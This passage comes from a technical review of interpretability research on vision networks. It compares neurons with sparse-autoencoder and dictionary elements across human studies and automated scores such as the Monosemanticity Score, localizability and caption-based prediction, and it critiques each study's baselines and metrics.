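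Principal components also described the layer more compactly than neurons did. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in activations, while the same share took 2,782 neurons. The task measures whether images change smoothly along a direction, which the forced-choice test does not, so it is hard to say whether sparse elements would have done better than the principal components. But part of the advantage over neurons may come simply from describing a layer by patterns that its neurons share.

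Two networks are too few to separate these explanations. ResNet-50 and VGG16 differ in depth, width, design, parameter count and alignment, and any of these could explain the difference. A measure unrelated to interpretability would still have an even chance of ranking two networks in the right order. The difference itself is also not very reliable, because ResNet-50 gained 8.9 points with matched categories and 4.7 without, a spread about as large as the gap between the two networks.

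The choice of unit also affects which network seems easier to understand. In the matched experiments, VGG16's neurons scored only 0.9 points higher than ResNet-50's, but with dictionary elements ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points. These human results conflict with the MIS ranking of the two networks, so automated scores for neurons could not have settled which network is easier to understand. A comparison based only on neurons may mostly measure how well each network's features align with its neurons.

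### Correct answers without useful examples

If the category shortcut works better in some networks than in others, it will also bias comparisons between them, because people will score higher on those networks without understanding them better. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues directly measured how well the shortcut works in two models from the 2023 human study, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32.

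The researchers kept the trials almost unchanged but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what activates the neuron. The weakly activating images stayed, so participants could still rule out the query image that resembled them. Without this shortcut, participants should have scored 50%.

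For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both groups scored above chance, and the shortcut was clearly more useful for ResNet-50.

This undermines the 2023 ranking, in which ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 above its own, so by this measure the order reverses and the transformer's neurons seem easier to understand.

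The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, though. A network with a high baseline has less room to improve, so one could instead divide each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100%. By that measure, ResNet-50 gains 23 of a possible 40 points (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gains 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%), so the two models are roughly tied. The control experiment is good evidence that the original three-point lead meant little, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

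The comparison between ResNet-50 and VGG16 has the same weakness. Nobody has published the baseline for VGG16, or for either network with matched categories. ResNet-50's 3.6-point lead with dictionary elements is smaller than the 6.4-point difference between the baselines of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Matching the categories probably narrowed any such difference but did not remove the shortcut entirely.

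Comparing neurons with dictionary elements inside one network is safer, because subtracting one score from the other cancels any baseline they share. In the first ResNet-50 experiment, the gain is 4.7 points whether the baseline is 50% or 60%. As a share of the neurons' score above the baseline, the gain rises from 16% to 25% with the higher baseline, because less of the neurons' score then reflects real understanding.

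The control used only neurons, however, so dictionary elements might have a different baseline. If an element's strongest images more often come from a single category, people may find it easier to rule out the wrong query without recognizing the pattern. For a rough estimate, suppose that people either recognize the pattern or use this shortcut, which gives the right answer 60% of the time for neurons. The neurons' score of 78.8% then means that people recognize the pattern in 47% of trials. If they recognized it equally often for dictionary elements, the shortcut would have to work 69% of the time to produce the elements' score of 83.5%.

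The shortcut may distort the size of the dictionary elements' lead over neurons, but it probably does not account for all of it. The matched experiment made the shortcut harder to use. If the lead came from the shortcut, this should have lowered the elements' score and narrowed the gap. Instead, the elements' score rose from 83.5% to 85.1%, while the neurons' score fell.

### A dictionary for one neuron at a time

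All the elements in these experiments came from matrix factorization, so the results do not show how well people would understand an SAE's directions. Each dictionary also had only ten elements and described 300 images, whereas an SAE usually has thousands of elements and learns them from the activations on a whole training set. An SAE can separate rare patterns that ten elements would have to merge, but it can also split one recognizable pattern into several narrow ones. Either could change the score, and it is hard to know in which direction without a direct test.

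Fitting each dictionary around a single neuron, starting from images that activate it, is a good way to test whether a confusing neuron contains a clearer pattern. But researchers who want to understand a whole layer need one dictionary that covers all of its activations, including patterns that never strongly activate any single neuron. Eighty separate dictionaries are not a substitute, since they may contain near-copies of the same element and leave out other patterns.

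The small dictionaries may also reflect how 300 images happen to group together. All three experiments used trained networks, so they cannot show how much of the gain depends on what a network has learned. Klindt and colleagues had found that K-means directions beat neurons on an automated score even in a network with random weights. Running the human test on such a network would show whether people also find those directions clearer.

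## Sparse autoencoders in vision transformers, 2025 and 2026

The dictionaries that people tested in convolutional networks had only ten elements each, while studies of vision transformers have used SAEs with up to 65,536, trained on a layer's activations for all of ImageNet. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE elements with neurons in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

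CLIP's image encoder keeps a list of numbers for each image patch, plus one called the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the class token at four depths in the residual stream and on the encoder's final output. The neurons in their comparison are the individual entries of those same lists. This is a weak baseline, because there is less reason to expect features to line up with single neurons there than in the feedforward layers used in the 2023 human study.

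### The Monosemanticity Score

The Monosemanticity Score (MS) is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly. The calculation has three steps:

1. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their lists.
2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image n aₙ.
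3. Compute MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

The table gives the average and best score in each layer. The column headings give the number of dictionary elements relative to the number of neurons. The averages come from the appendix to an earlier version of the paper. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of the dictionary alone as well as from the whole. They kept about 20 elements active per image.

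| Layer | Neurons | Elements, ×1 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.84 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.03 / 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.93 | 0.10 / 0.96 | 0.06 / 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.23 / 0.87 | 0.23 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.20 / 0.96 | 0.12 / 1.00 |
| Final output | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.91 | 0.13 / 1.00 |

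The paper's main table lists only the best scores, which are much more flattering than the averages. The best of 65,536 elements will tend to beat the best of 1,024 even if the typical element is no better. A score of 1.00 probably comes from an element active on just a few nearly identical photographs. The worst elements in the largest dictionaries score as low as −0.14, below any neuron.

In the later layers, the average interpretability score rises until the dictionary has about four times as many elements as there are neurons, then falls. The number of elements above any given score keeps growing, so a larger dictionary contains more clear elements but also a larger share of unclear ones. In the final output, about 90% of the elements scored higher than the neurons even when there were equally many of each, so the gain does not depend on having more units.

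Sparsity had a larger effect. In one set of SAEs on the final output, the average MS was 0.07 with 50 active elements per image, 0.16 with 20 and 0.37 with one. But the SAE with one active element accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 75% for the SAE with 50. The highest-scoring elements may therefore describe only a small part of what the layer represents.

### Why every neuron scores 0.01

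The neurons' scores average 0.0135 in every layer, and the best and worst both round to 0.01. This uniformity is more likely to arise because the MS mostly measures how rarely a unit is active than because a thousand neurons are all equally hard to understand.

Suppose that 100 of 50,000 images show cats, and that any two cat images have a similarity of 0.7. An SAE element activates at 1 on the cat images and 0 on the rest, so only pairs of cat images count and its MS is 0.7. A neuron also activates at 1 on the cat images, but its activation on the other images varies between 0 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5, regardless of what they show. Pairs of cat images make up about 0.002% of the neuron's total weight, so its MS is close to the average similarity of two random images. Both units have the same maximally activating images, so a participant in the forced-choice task would understand them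 equally well.

Neurons in a residual stream are active to some degree on almost every image, while an SAE element is usually zero. This difference alone would produce a large gap in MS. The gap has some meaning, since a unit that is inactive on unrelated images is easier to describe completely. But it does not show that the images that most strongly activate an SAE element are more alike than those that most strongly activate a neuron.

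Ratios of these scores are even less informative, because they depend on the model used to judge similarity. With DINOv2, the average element in the final output (×4) scores 17 times as high as the average neuron. With a smaller version of CLIP, Pach and colleagues found averages of 0.62 for the same elements and 0.48 for neurons, a ratio of only 1.3.

The choice of judge may also explain why the average rises with depth. DINOv2 is good at recognizing objects. An element for diagonal stripes might activate on images of zebras and deckchairs. A person could see what these images have in common, but DINOv2 might score them as very different.

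### People's judgments of the same units

Pach and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score (MS) with people's judgments of 1,000 pairs of units. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three of the 71 workers judged each pair, and the majority chose the unit with the higher MS in 82.8% of pairs. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

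In the final output, the average element (×4) scores 0.22 above the average neuron, and people agreed with the MS on 71% of pairs that far apart. With CLIP as the judge, the gap is 0.14, and people agreed on 81% of such pairs. People might therefore prefer a typical element's images to a typical neuron's in seven or eight out of ten comparisons. This estimate is rough because the pairs mixed neurons with elements from three SAEs, and the results are grouped by difference in score rather than by type of unit. If the MS underrates neurons, the true figure is lower.

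Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared elements with neurons more directly in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained SAEs on every layer of the residual stream in three transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labeled images), then drew 640 units per layer from a mixture of elements and neurons. Raters who did not know which was which scored each unit as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). To guard against bias, 16 people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the elements significantly higher in every layer.

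This is the clearest evidence that people find SAE elements easier to understand than neurons in a vision transformer. How much easier is unclear, because the paper presents the averages only in a chart. The raters also judged only whether a unit seemed interpretable and did not have to predict anything about it. Elements in the middle layers got lower ratings than those in early and late layers, and some of them responded to things that are hard to put into words, such as the narrow space between two objects.

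Kim and colleagues also tested whether a few elements could account for the network's output. They kept only the most influential units in each layer and measured how much of the score for the image's class remained. Averaged over different numbers of units, elements preserved 94% of the score in the supervised ViT, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, while neurons preserved 61%, 43% and 32%. As with the dictionary elements in ResNet-50, the comparison favors units that combine many neurons, but it suggests that the clearer units also influence the network's output.

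A dictionary with a hundred copies of one clear element would still have a high average score. Pach and colleagues found little sign of such repetition in a dictionary of 12,288 elements, where only 20 of 75 million pairs shared 11 or more of the 16 images that activated each element most strongly. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, proposed measuring both clarity and variety with odd-one-out tasks, in which an image-similarity model replaces the human participant. Their method works for both neurons and SAE elements, but the published abstract gives no scores for either.

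### Pointing and describing

All these tests measure whether the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues instead tested what people could do with their understanding of an SAE element. They compared six transformers. Two were supervised ViTs, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were base-size versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, which are foundation models, trained on broad data for use in many tasks. SigLIP is a Google model that, like CLIP, learns from captions.

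The SAEs had ten times as many elements as the last layer had neurons. The researchers chose 559 varied images and took the three elements that contributed most to each model's classification of each image, excluding elements active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 500 to 1,300 different elements per model. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

For each element, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it strongly, nine photographs, and heatmaps of the regions that activate it. In the pointing task, they then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the element to respond. Because this task has no wrong image to rule out, participants could not use the shortcut that inflated forced-choice scores.

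The score for a click, called localizability, depends on p, the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap with a lower value than the clicked one. Let p_μ be the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. Then

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p is below p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If 70% of pixels are below the mean activation and the clicked pixel is above 94% of pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a spot of average activation, although Colin and colleagues call it the chance level. Random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, where p_μ is the share of pixels below the mean, which gives 0.4 here. People who ignored the examples and clicked on the main object might score higher than random clicks would.

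In the second task, participants described the element in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the photographs that activate the element, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same element. The table gives the median for each model, with localizability as a percentage.

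| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the elements of all four foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability and agreement. People can feel they understand a unit and still be wrong about where it responds, which is a reason for caution about ratings like those Kim and colleagues collected.

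Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but they tested too few models to rule out a moderate trade-off. Localizability correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with accuracy at dividing images into labeled regions, and 0.12 with the ability to tell which patches belong to the same object. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. The −0.48 is close to the −0.5 that the MIS survey found between accuracy and neuron scores across 835 networks.

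Heatmap concentration predicted localizability, with a correlation of 0.91. People did better when an element responded to one small region than when its response was spread over the scene. Concentration also predicted plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82), neither of which involves clicking, though part of its correlation with localizability could come from the scoring, since both measures use heatmaps. Random clicks score lower on concentrated heatmaps, so the random baseline does not explain the result. The 2023 human study found no such relation across individual neurons, perhaps because its forced-choice task does not test whether people can tell where a unit responds.

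Any test based on location has to define where an element "is". Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, showed that the patch where an element is most active may not be the one that causes the activation. People who see only the most active patches could therefore be misled. In CLIP, an element they labeled "Despair" was most active on a patch of background, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image triggered it. They checked 100 elements per layer by hand and found that such cases were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% of elements in layer 22. Colin and colleagues largely avoided this problem by covering parts of the image at random and measuring how the activation changed, so their heatmaps show causes.

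ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair in the study that differ mainly in size. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters and scored 5.7 points higher on localizability, slightly higher on agreement and the same on plausibility. However, its SAE also had twice as many elements, and one pair is too few to establish a trend. The study did not test neurons, so it is unclear whether ViT-B also gained more from the SAE. The comparisons with neurons vary size even less. Kim and colleagues used only base-size models. Pach and colleagues found the same pattern in four image encoders, all with roughly 300 to 400 million parameters. The appendix to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives a scaling law, but it predicts an SAE's reconstruction error from the size and sparsity of its dictionary, not interpretability from model size.

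### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a test from research on language models. A unit counts as interpretable if a short description of it is enough to predict its activations:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a model write a caption for each square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate the element, along with its activation on each square. The model writes a one-sentence explanation.
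3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions from ten new images, five that strongly activate the element and five random ones. It predicts the activation on each of the 160 squares.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The language model described one element as responding to green vegetation, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the element's real activations. Most elements scored much lower, with averages from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of transformer, image collection and SAE type. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the captions carry useful information.

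The averages could be low even if the elements are easy to understand, because a caption such as "brown and white feathers" leaves out most of what is visible, and any error in the captions carries over to the explanation and the predictions. The task is also demanding. In a survey by the same researchers, 16 people looked at the images themselves for two elements, one for branches and one for water. Most named the right concept, but their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 images, the correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Two elements are too few to show that the score works in general.

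Many of the SAEs were also not sparse. In the standard ones, about half of the 12,288 elements were active at once, and in a second type 20% were. Both counts are far higher than the number of neurons in the layer. The third type was sparse, with about 100 active elements, and it had the highest score in six of the nine combinations of transformer and image collection.

Chiaburu and colleagues report that the MS and the caption-based score do not correlate, and conclude that no single measure is enough to verify interpretability. The conclusion may be right, but their version of the MS divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight, which lowers the scores of units that are rarely active. In the cat example, the element's score would fall from 0.7 to about 0.000003, while the neuron would score about 0.003, a thousand times more. The lack of correlation is therefore weak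 evidence about the MS that Pach and colleagues used.

The same problem affects their comparison with neurons in DINOv2, which used photographs of birds. Neurons had a higher MS than SAE elements in all four layers tested, as expected from this formula. On the caption-based score, SAE elements averaged 0.35 in the last layer and neurons 0.28. The elements also scored higher in the three earlier layers, but the neuron averages there exclude most neurons, because their predicted and actual activations were both zero. Only the last layer therefore gives a usable comparison, and it shows a modest advantage for an SAE that was barely sparse.

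### Annotated concepts and random baselines

Another approach is to compare elements with concepts that people have already marked in images. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, Klotz and colleagues (2026) did this for vision SAEs with photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Scoring against annotations does not depend on a similarity model or a captioner. But annotations cover only the concepts that someone chose to label, so an element for an unlabeled pattern could fail the test even if people would recognize the pattern.

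None of these tests included a transformer with random weights as a control. In language models, automated scores can be similar for trained and random transformers, but the closest result in vision is still the K-means comparison from 2023. The studies of CLIP, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT therefore do not show how much of the SAEs' advantage over neurons would also appear in an untrained transformer.
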